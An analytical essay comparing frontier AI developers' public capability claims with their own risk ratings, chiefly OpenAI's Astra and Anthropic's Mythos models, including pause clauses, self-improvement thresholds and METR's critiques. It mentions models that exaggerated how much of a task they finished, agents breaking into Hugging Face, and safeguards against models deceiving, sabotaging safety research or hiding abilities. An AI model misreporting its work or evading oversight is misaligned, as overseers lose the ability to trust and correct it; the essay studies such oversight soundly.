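Under the clause on rivals, OpenAI can reduce its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards prevent less harm once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

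The clause is weak because the least careful developer can lower the standard for others. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's are at 80 when a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 30. OpenAI could then lower its own to just above 30, provided it judged that this added little risk. OpenAI itself would decide whether to use the clause. Fortune reported that experts were split over the 2025 revision as a whole, although several praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily.

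OpenAI also has to interpret its policy to apply it. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. This fits the policy if those requirements were the necessary safeguards, which OpenAI itself specifies. But someone who read the policy in 2025 could reasonably have expected a complete stop.

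OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But the preliminary finding on Astra came first, and OpenAI announced 11 days later that it would revise the framework. It argued that rapid progress called for a broader approach, with stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. At the end of September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

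Those practices were stricter than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sealed environments for research, tests of a model's behavior before staff use it, and protections against misuse after release. So a revision can add duties as well as remove them. But until a company writes new practices into its policy, it can drop them and no one can point to a broken commitment.

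Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it "dialed back that language" in a February 2026 policy revision, according to Axios. The revision also removed the cyber category, whose threshold the previous policy had left undecided, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

Anthropic reasoned that safety is "a collective action problem" because the total risk depends on several developers. If one company stops and its rivals continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone much safer. Google DeepMind reasons similarly, writing in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

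Outside reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" in an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks. They found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns, so the panel was not neutral, but anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies. The panel ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a grade of C+.

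The argument from collective action is reasonable for a single company, but every company can make it. If they all do, none pauses, however dangerous the models become. A promise to pause if rivals do the same would avoid this, but companies would need a way to check what their rivals are doing.

Axios reported that Anthropic's case for continuing in August 2026 rested on safeguards set out in a 186-page report. The company might have reached the same decision under its old policy. But outsiders now have to judge whether a long argument about safeguards is convincing, which is harder than checking whether a company kept a promise to stop.

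### The same freedom in AGI claims

Developers have even more freedom with claims about AGI, because no policy sets which tests they must run or who must approve the result. They can choose favorable benchmarks and a loose definition, such as matching people at most valuable work instead of outperforming them. With the five tests described above, reporting the highest score would overstate ability by about 5.8 points. If a company reported the highest score in its launch announcement and the lowest in its system card, the two would differ by about 11.6 points on average, though both would be correct scores for the same ability.

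A personal remark can also take the place of a company statement, as Brockman's did at the Astra launch. Axios put the words "Welcome to the AGI era" in its headline and attributed them to OpenAI. The company got the publicity of an official claim without formally making one. Anyone comparing that claim with Astra's risk tiers must first decide whether an opinion the president gave at the company's own briefing counts as the company's position.

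## GPT-6 Astra on both scales

Astra is the closest thing so far to a fair test of whether developers rate their own models high on AGI and low on risk, because OpenAI's claims and risk ratings are close enough in time and subject to compare directly. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI talked about AGI and published Astra's risk tiers. Three days later it made a claim about automating its own research, an ability that one of the tiers measures.

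### The launch claim and the tiers

Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was a personal view, not a formal declaration by OpenAI. Axios quoted him telling reporters "I think it might be about this model" when discussing whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI. But Franzen reported his view as the company's position. It seems fair to treat the remark as a company claim, because Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its launch briefing.

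In the system card, OpenAI gave Astra three ratings:

| Category | Tier | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software without human guidance |
| Biological and chemical | High, as a precaution | Astra exceeded three of four indicative thresholds |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on a test of fixing research bugs |

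The cybersecurity and biology tiers are not low enough to contradict the AGI claim, but the self-improvement tier is harder to reconcile with it. To reach High in self-improvement, Astra would have to help OpenAI's researchers about as much as a good mid-career engineering assistant would. Such an assistant works at a computer, where OpenAI said Astra excelled, and OpenAI's researchers presumably know better than most customers how to use the company's models. If Astra outperformed people at most valuable work, it would be odd for it to fall short of this standard.

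However, OpenAI's engineers are probably well above average even among engineers, so a model could beat typical workers at most jobs without matching OpenAI's staff. The AGI claim is too vague to settle the question, but OpenAI's later claim about research is much more specific.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The cybersecurity rating is the strongest evidence in this case against the suspicion. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, so if it had wanted to avoid trouble, it could have given Astra the same High rating as its predecessor. Instead, after a few days of test results, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, and announced this the next day.

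| Date (2026) | OpenAI's assessment | What happened to work on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Some training and testing continued, but many jobs were still on hold, as was the largest planned training run |
| 28 August | No new assessment | OpenAI restarted the large training run |
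| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release but still held back some smaller experiments |
| 3 September | Critical, in the system card | OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations |

OpenAI kept testing during those weeks, and the evidence got stronger. In one test with 22 targets inspired by software in the company's own systems, Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. In a separate trial, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours. The outside testers at Irregular also found Astra much stronger than Sol.

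But OpenAI was under pressure to take the Critical threshold seriously. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Safety experts then argued in Fortune (2026), 13 days before the preliminary finding on Astra, that OpenAI's models might already have crossed the threshold. If they had not, one expert said, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked. A High rating would have been hard to defend for a model that was clearly better at hacking, and a high cyber rating can also help sell a model.

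OpenAI's decision therefore shows that it will use its highest tier when the evidence is strong and critics are paying attention. It is less evidence of how the company would rate an ability that outsiders can't easily test. If the experts in July were right, OpenAI should also have used that tier one model earlier.

### A partial pause

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, as it explained on 18 August. Researchers used most of the freed computing power for other models.

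The order of events allowed OpenAI to avoid a complete halt without clearly breaking its policy. On 7 August it had only a preliminary finding, but the halt applies to a model that has reached the threshold. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had already specified safeguards that it considered sufficient. A developer that always builds its safeguards between the preliminary finding and the confirmed rating would never have to stop completely.

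OpenAI may not have chosen this order to evade the rule. It began pausing work 25 days before it confirmed the rating, sooner than if it had waited for certainty. The framework also directs the Safety Advisory Group to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. But the halt clause constrains OpenAI less than its wording suggests. This also makes a Critical rating less disruptive, so OpenAI has less reason to avoid one.

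### The research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an "automated research intern". It described this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Sam Altman had publicly set the goal in October 2025 with a deadline of September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI based its claim on "our measurements" but didn't state what result would have counted as failure.

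OpenAI presented the intern as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Willison (2026) said of this idea, "I think it's their new AGI." If OpenAI does start to promote self-improvement instead of AGI, outsiders will be able to check its public claims more easily, because its safety framework already has a threshold for that ability.

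The High threshold, by comparison, requires an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher" of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

| | Research intern | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable worker | An intern | A strong mid-career research engineer |
| Role | Does well-defined tasks under human direction | Assists a researcher |
| Length of tasks | Up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time | Not specified |
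| What OpenAI has to measure | Whether the system can do the tasks | The model's impact on OpenAI's researchers |
| Consequence of reaching it | None | Security controls |

OpenAI describes reaching the threshold as an early warning that self-improvement may be starting to speed up. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety and security work it would need for a Critical model.

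### The missing pass mark

The system card's most direct evidence on self-improvement is a test with 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI wrote that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but the card's text doesn't state that threshold, though OpenAI published the indicative threshold for every biology test.

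If Astra fell short with 32 of the 41 bugs, the missing threshold must be at least 33, or about 80.5%. Astra could have missed it by anywhere from one to nine bugs. The test is also too small to show reliably whether Astra's true success rate is above or below a threshold of 80% or 85%. If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers meet, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%.

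OpenAI ran four other self-improvement tests, including speeding up the training of a small language model and competing in data-science contests. The card's text gives no indicative threshold for any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that this part of the card poorly explained how to interpret the results, and he could not tell where the threshold lay.

### The case that the two ratings agree

OpenAI can argue that interns are less capable than mid-career engineers. Managers give interns well-defined tasks, but expect mid-career engineers to take a vague problem, work out what needs doing and notice when the plan is failing.

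OpenAI's data give this argument some support. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI also wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The benefits were uneven too. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent more than ten times as much on agents as the typical researcher. He concluded that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly. The threshold refers to "every" researcher, so large gains for a tenth of the staff might not meet it.

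OpenAI itself cautioned that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as the amount of code written. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

### The case that they conflict

OpenAI may instead have described nearly the same ability in both places and set a higher standard for the risk tier. The threshold concerns an *assistant*, which also works under a researcher's direction. A human research engineer might spend most of the week writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs for a research question somebody else chose. The fact that people still set OpenAI's priorities therefore doesn't show that Astra was below High.

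The figure on interventions is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI gave no comparable figure for people. A researcher who hands a colleague a day's work often answers a question or corrects a mistake along the way. If engineers also need an intervention on over half of such tasks, the agents are no worse in this respect. The bug test has the same problem. Somebody at OpenAI solved each of the 41 bugs, but a single mid-career engineer might not have solved more than 32.

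The threshold is based on impact, and a model can have the same impact as an engineer without working like one, because researchers can run many agents at once. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. One human assistant per researcher would add about one workday for every workday of the researcher's. Agents would match that contribution if each of their workdays were worth about 32% of an engineer's (1 ÷ 3.1). If half the agents' time went on failed or duplicated work, each remaining workday would have to be worth about 65%.

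Nobody has published the real value of an agent-workday, and the 3.1 figure is easy to misread. Kahn's article described it as "more than three days of research output" for each day people worked, but OpenAI had measured effort, not output. eWeek was more careful, saying that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Heavy users also raise the average well above the typical researcher's figure.

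OpenAI was also less cautious here than in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that Astra "does not reach our High threshold", although the only result it compared with an indicative threshold may have missed that threshold by one bug. The framework allows this, but OpenAI didn't explain why it treated the areas differently.

But OpenAI had little to gain by keeping this rating low. A High rating would have required only security controls, and Astra already had stricter ones because it was rated Critical in cybersecurity. Three days later, OpenAI also volunteered that AI was "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It would probably not have published this if it had been hiding the ability to avoid alarming the public with two serious ratings at once.

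The intern announcement was about a "system" and relied on data from before Astra's release, when many researchers would have been using older models. A strict comparison needs both statements to be about the same model. But if OpenAI reached its intern goal mostly with weaker models, Astra would have been further above an intern's level and closer to the threshold.

Astra was probably a borderline case. OpenAI describes the intern in slightly weaker terms than High, so its claims about the two don't directly contradict each other. But OpenAI's data would have supported a High rating if the company had been as cautious as it was in biology.

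### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI changed the self-improvement rating with its next Astra release. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 72 days after the intern announcement, and rated it High. It rated the companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

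Mowshowitz (2026) had expected the rating and, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI "kudos" for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, though Mowshowitz doubted these steps would be enough if the danger were serious.

The new rating is evidence that OpenAI is willing to assign a High rating in the category that outsiders find hardest to check. The evidence would be stronger if the rating had stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. The short interval between the ratings also suggests that the September model was not far below the threshold, unless the model improved unusually fast in between. The interval doesn't show whether the September rating was right, because OpenAI could have assigned High in November whether it had been careful or had delayed an overdue rating.

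OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally* deployed model to reach High for self-improvement. This leaves open whether a model that OpenAI used only internally reached that level earlier. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, is an obvious candidate. Internal models matter as much as released ones in this category, because a developer can use them to speed up its own research.

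### What OpenAI could disclose

The easiest disclosure would be the indicative threshold for the bug test and the date OpenAI set it. If OpenAI chose 95% before testing Astra, the low rating was reasonable by its own standard. A threshold of 80%, or one set after seeing the score, would make the rating look much less justified. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) partly improves on this by separating the tests OpenAI used to assess High self-improvement from those it included only for information.

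Knowing how human engineers do on the same bugs would also help. OpenAI could give the bugs to several mid-career research engineers who had not seen them before, with the same tools and a fixed amount of time for each. If the engineers averaged 30 out of 41, Astra would already have matched them on this kind of work. If they averaged 39, the case for a lower tier would be much stronger.

Neither disclosure would fully settle this, because the threshold is about impact on researchers and a bug test measures only what the model can do. OpenAI's post on research acceleration comes closer, but it doesn't convert its figures into the threshold's terms. To do that, OpenAI would need to estimate how much more its researchers accomplish than they did in 2024, and how much of the difference comes from AI instead of extra computing power. It could, for example, have randomly chosen teams work without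 agents for a few weeks and compare the results. OpenAI would lose some research time, but it could then say whether the gain was as large as a good assistant would provide.

An outside evaluator would make any of these results more credible. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* noted that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Astra's card also had no outside evaluators for self-improvement.

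The post is mainly about the Critical threshold, which it criticizes as too late and too vague. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months of research would produce almost three years of progress. The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when a model can succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would measure this using a method from METR. This limit would be easier to check than "impact", but a model might greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks without ever reaching the limit.

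## Other models and developers on both scales

OpenAI's ratings of Astra are well documented, but they are one company's judgment of one model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also assess whether their models can speed up AI research and have commented publicly on that ability, but their thresholds differ from OpenAI's. Some developers have published no rating of their models' ability to speed up AI research.

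### Anthropic's Opus models

Until early 2026 Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which required stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. It had ruled out the need for ASL-3 with earlier models but could not do so with Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to require it.

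At the same launch, Anthropic advertised Opus 4 as the best coding model in the world, so it described the model as both very capable and possibly dangerous. The danger rating is better evidence of honesty than the advertisement, because a high rating in biology usually hurts a developer more than it helps. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it probably gained more prestige from the rating than most companies would have.

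Anthropic's threshold for AI research at the time required a model to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. The company had set scores in advance on several AI research tests, and a model scoring below them was clearly short of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached those scores in November 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model.

The tests could therefore no longer settle whether the model had reached the threshold. Similar doubt in biology had led Anthropic to choose the higher tier, but here the company kept the lower one, partly because of a staff survey. None of the 18 employees surveyed, who were among the heaviest users of the model, thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic also expected Opus 4.5 to fail to stay on track over several weeks of work and to collaborate poorly. The company added that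 ruling out the threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he uninstalled his usual code editor after Opus 4.5 came out because he had done all his coding in a terminal for weeks (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Heavy users at Anthropic estimated that the model doubled their productivity at the median and more than tripled it on average. Neither statement contradicts the rating, because a junior researcher also has to investigate unclear problems and keep a project going for weeks.

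For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic's tests were nearly all saturated by then. In one test of making a program run faster, an experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup, above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold.

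METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
- Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with the employees who had given reassuring answers.
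- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short.
- Anthropic told participants that the survey would help it rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading in it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

The first problem is the most serious because if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all of them would have ticked "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result while its experts saw a large risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown how hard this is.

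METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published evidence did not establish it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to the use of a survey, though he thought every other developer's system was worse.

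Anthropic had little to gain from an artificially low rating. In November 2025, a model that crossed the AI research threshold needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written argument that the model would not do serious harm by pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic had also promised to write this argument for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The company said this would spare it "difficult calls about edge cases". The promise left Anthropic with much less reason to underrate a model and somewhat less reason to measure it carefully.

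### Mythos and the doubling threshold

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. Under its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress, which it takes to mean doubling the pace.

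The first condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which concerned a single entry-level job. The second is easier in one respect, because the pace of research could double while people were still directing it. METR had criticized Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 for overlooking this possibility.

Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and said it was on the expected trend. But the company limited the help that Fable 5, the version for general use, would give customers who were building advanced language models. It did so "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development", according to a passage from the *System Card* that a reader copied to an online discussion. Anthropic would not tell customers when the limit applied, although it later revised the policy.

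The two statements are compatible, since a model can speed up research without doubling its pace or replacing anyone. The limit also kept a useful tool from Anthropic's competitors, so one can't tell from it how dangerous the company thought the ability was.

When Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 below the threshold on 1 September, it gave most weight to its staff's daily experience with the model. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It did use a newer test called CoBench, in which a model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research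 staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

Anthropic published a pass mark, which OpenAI did not do for Astra's bug test. But Anthropic quoted no examples of the failures its staff had seen, so readers have to take its most important evidence on trust. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on safety documents from four developers, argues that readers should be able to follow each step from a measured behavior to a safety claim, and that when a step is missing, they get only "a summary of institutional judgement".

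The evidence on pace was even harder to check, because Anthropic removed many of its indicators from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

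It is true but misleading to say that a best estimate of 1.97 is below two, because no measurement of research progress is accurate to the second decimal place. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

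A second METR study, published on the same day in November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but its opening summary omitted the restriction to well-defined tasks.

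Whether this crosses the threshold depends partly on the phrase "AI-attributable". In its system card, Anthropic looked for a sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which counts only the part of the speedup due to AI. Assuming that the causes simply add up, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it.

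Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's July 2026 policy differently. She takes the threshold to require that the overall pace double and that AI be a plausible cause, so a doubling mostly due to AI would be enough. She concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

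Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's two reports, and again rated the model below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's biology rating but objected to this one, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". According to its summary (METR, 2026), METR had told Anthropic in September that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. But METR said this before it finished its larger study, and full automation is only one of the two ways to cross the threshold.

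Anthropic's ratings of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 may therefore be too low, but its public claims were not much higher. Brinsa notes that in September Dario Amodei warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged developers to slow down. Cotra reports that the company told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both statements are consistent with a rating just below the threshold. Comparing public claims with ratings would have revealed no discrepancy here, because the important difference was between the public and private versions of the same risk report.

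In biology Anthropic has been more cautious. It treats its recent Mythos models as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, although it says it cannot be fully confident of this. It rated Mythos 5.1 below the next threshold, which requires a model to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but still applied stricter safeguards to it than to its weaker models. Anthropic gave the lower rating because the model rarely had new ideas, made poor strategic judgments, sometimes misrepresented published research, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored practical limits.

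### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind has two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches one if it could do the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. It reaches the other if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Each threshold has a lower "alert threshold", used to identify models that are getting close.

Google DeepMind rated Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, below its thresholds for autonomy and for speeding up research. The company used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks designed by METR, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalog of AI agents hosted by MIT. Gemini 4 Argon also reached neither threshold, according to its model card (last updated 13 October 2026; Google DeepMind, *Model cards*). FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimates about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind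 will report crossing either threshold by the end of 2027.

Public statements by Google DeepMind's leaders fit these ratings. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said in March 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away. Google reported in 2026 that AI generates half of its new code, but that could be true while people still decide what to build and check the results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI has already arrived, but he thinks it came with language models in general rather than with a particular Gemini model.

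Google DeepMind loses little by being cautious, because its parent company earns most of its money from advertising and does not need to raise capital by promising AGI. This may make its public claims more reliable than OpenAI's, though it does not show whether its risk ratings are right.

Different companies' ratings also can't be used to rank their models, because their thresholds differ. On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, eight days after Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.2 below its own threshold. But OpenAI's standard, giving every researcher a good assistant, is probably lower than the one Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, which is doubling the pace of progress. The same model could easily pass OpenAI's threshold and fail the other two.

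The alert thresholds also give readers a warning that OpenAI's two tiers do not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the full one, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made bolder claims. Musk said in October 2025 that its planned Grok 5 model had a 10% chance of achieving AGI, and that the chance was rising. Grok 5 was unreleased, so there was no rating to set against this. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company described Grok 4.20 as achieving "state-of-the-art performance" on difficult academic and industry tests. The card covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, along with misuse and loss of control, but lists no assessment of AI research. Readers therefore cannot tell whether xAI thinks its models speed up its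 own work.

Meta made one of the most direct claims about self-improvement. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". Meta's safety framework at that time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It had no tier for AI research, so Zuckerberg's claim didn't require Meta to do anything under the framework. He also called the improvement slow, which suggests that Meta's systems were far from a threshold like OpenAI's.

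These gaps matter because a developer that leaves out a category can make much larger claims without contradicting itself. Anthropic gave critics something to attack by assessing an ability and publishing a doubtful rating.

### Missing and disputed ratings

Even companies with detailed safety frameworks have released models without publishing a rating. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The model card appeared weeks later, and one AI governance expert called it meager. Fortune reported that Google said it would release a fuller report once per model family. In April, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier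 model".

OpenAI's reason does not work for GPT-5.4 Pro, though it is sensible when a new model is clearly weaker than one the company has already tested. Pro versions use more computing power on each answer to get better results, and a stronger version may cross a threshold that a weaker one did not. The system card published with GPT-5.4 covered only the Thinking version, so OpenAI sold the Pro version without publishing safety evaluations of it. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version privately, but outsiders could not compare its advertised abilities with a rating of its dangers.

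GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, led to a dispute about what a high rating requires. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and bars misleading statements about whether they do. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them.

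OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI had explained this reading of the framework in the safety report it released with the model.

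The timing weakens OpenAI's defense, because a company that clarifies an ambiguous rule on the day the rule first applies can choose the reading that lets it proceed. OpenAI also advertised the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds like long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that users can steer the model during those tasks, and that the safeguards concern models that need no steering. The Midas Project's complaint is an accusation, not a ruling by a court or regulator. But the dispute shows that a developer can assign a high tier and still avoid some of the duties readers expect with it.

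GPT-5.3-Codex also provides the clearest test of the suspected divergence, because OpenAI published a claim and a risk rating about the same ability on the same day. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called it OpenAI's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said that the model did not reach High for self-improvement.

OpenAI's marketing exaggerated what GPT-5.3-Codex had done, but its rating of the model was probably right, and the two mostly don't conflict when the marketing claim is judged by the threshold's standard. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement. OpenAI had described using the model to manage deployments, fix bugs and handle test results, much as other software companies were using AI. A company can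 reasonably call a good debugging tool instrumental in making a product, but that tool may be worth much less to each researcher than a mid-career engineer, which is the comparison the threshold uses.

### The cases compared

The table gives each developer's public claim, its rating for the ability closest to that claim, and whether the claim is higher than the rating implies. Ratings are for AI research unless the table lists another category.

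| Model | Public claim | Rating | Divergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Best coding model in the world | Below threshold | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (November 2025, February 2026) | Creator of Claude Code no longer needs a code editor | Below threshold, partly or mainly on staff surveys | No, but METR found the evidence for 4.6 inadequate |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Too good at hacking for general sale | No cyber tiers | Cannot be tested |
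| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Recent models can accelerate their own development | Below threshold | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AI is increasingly building the next AI | Below threshold | No, but the rating may be too low |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | Below threshold | No, but the rating may be too low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Leads common benchmarks; AGI five to ten years away | Below threshold | No |
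| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | AI generates half of Google's new code | Below both thresholds | No |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | State of the art on difficult tests | None | Cannot be tested |
| Meta's models of mid-2025 | "Glimpses" of self-improvement | None | Cannot be tested |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | "Instrumental in creating itself" | Below High | In wording, probably not in substance |
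| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | A stronger version of GPT-5.4 | None published | Cannot be tested |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI has an automated research intern | Below High | Borderline |

None of the thirteen rows shows a clear divergence. The two doubtful cases come from OpenAI. Both concern AI research, partly because boasts are easiest to compare with ratings in that category.

The cases are also not a random sample. Most were included because somebody complained or because the model was famous, and a modest announcement with a matching rating rarely gets news coverage. This should make divergences look more common than they are. However, the four untestable rows may include some divergences, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to avoid being tested. The Anthropic rows are not independent of each other, since largely the same company procedures produced them.

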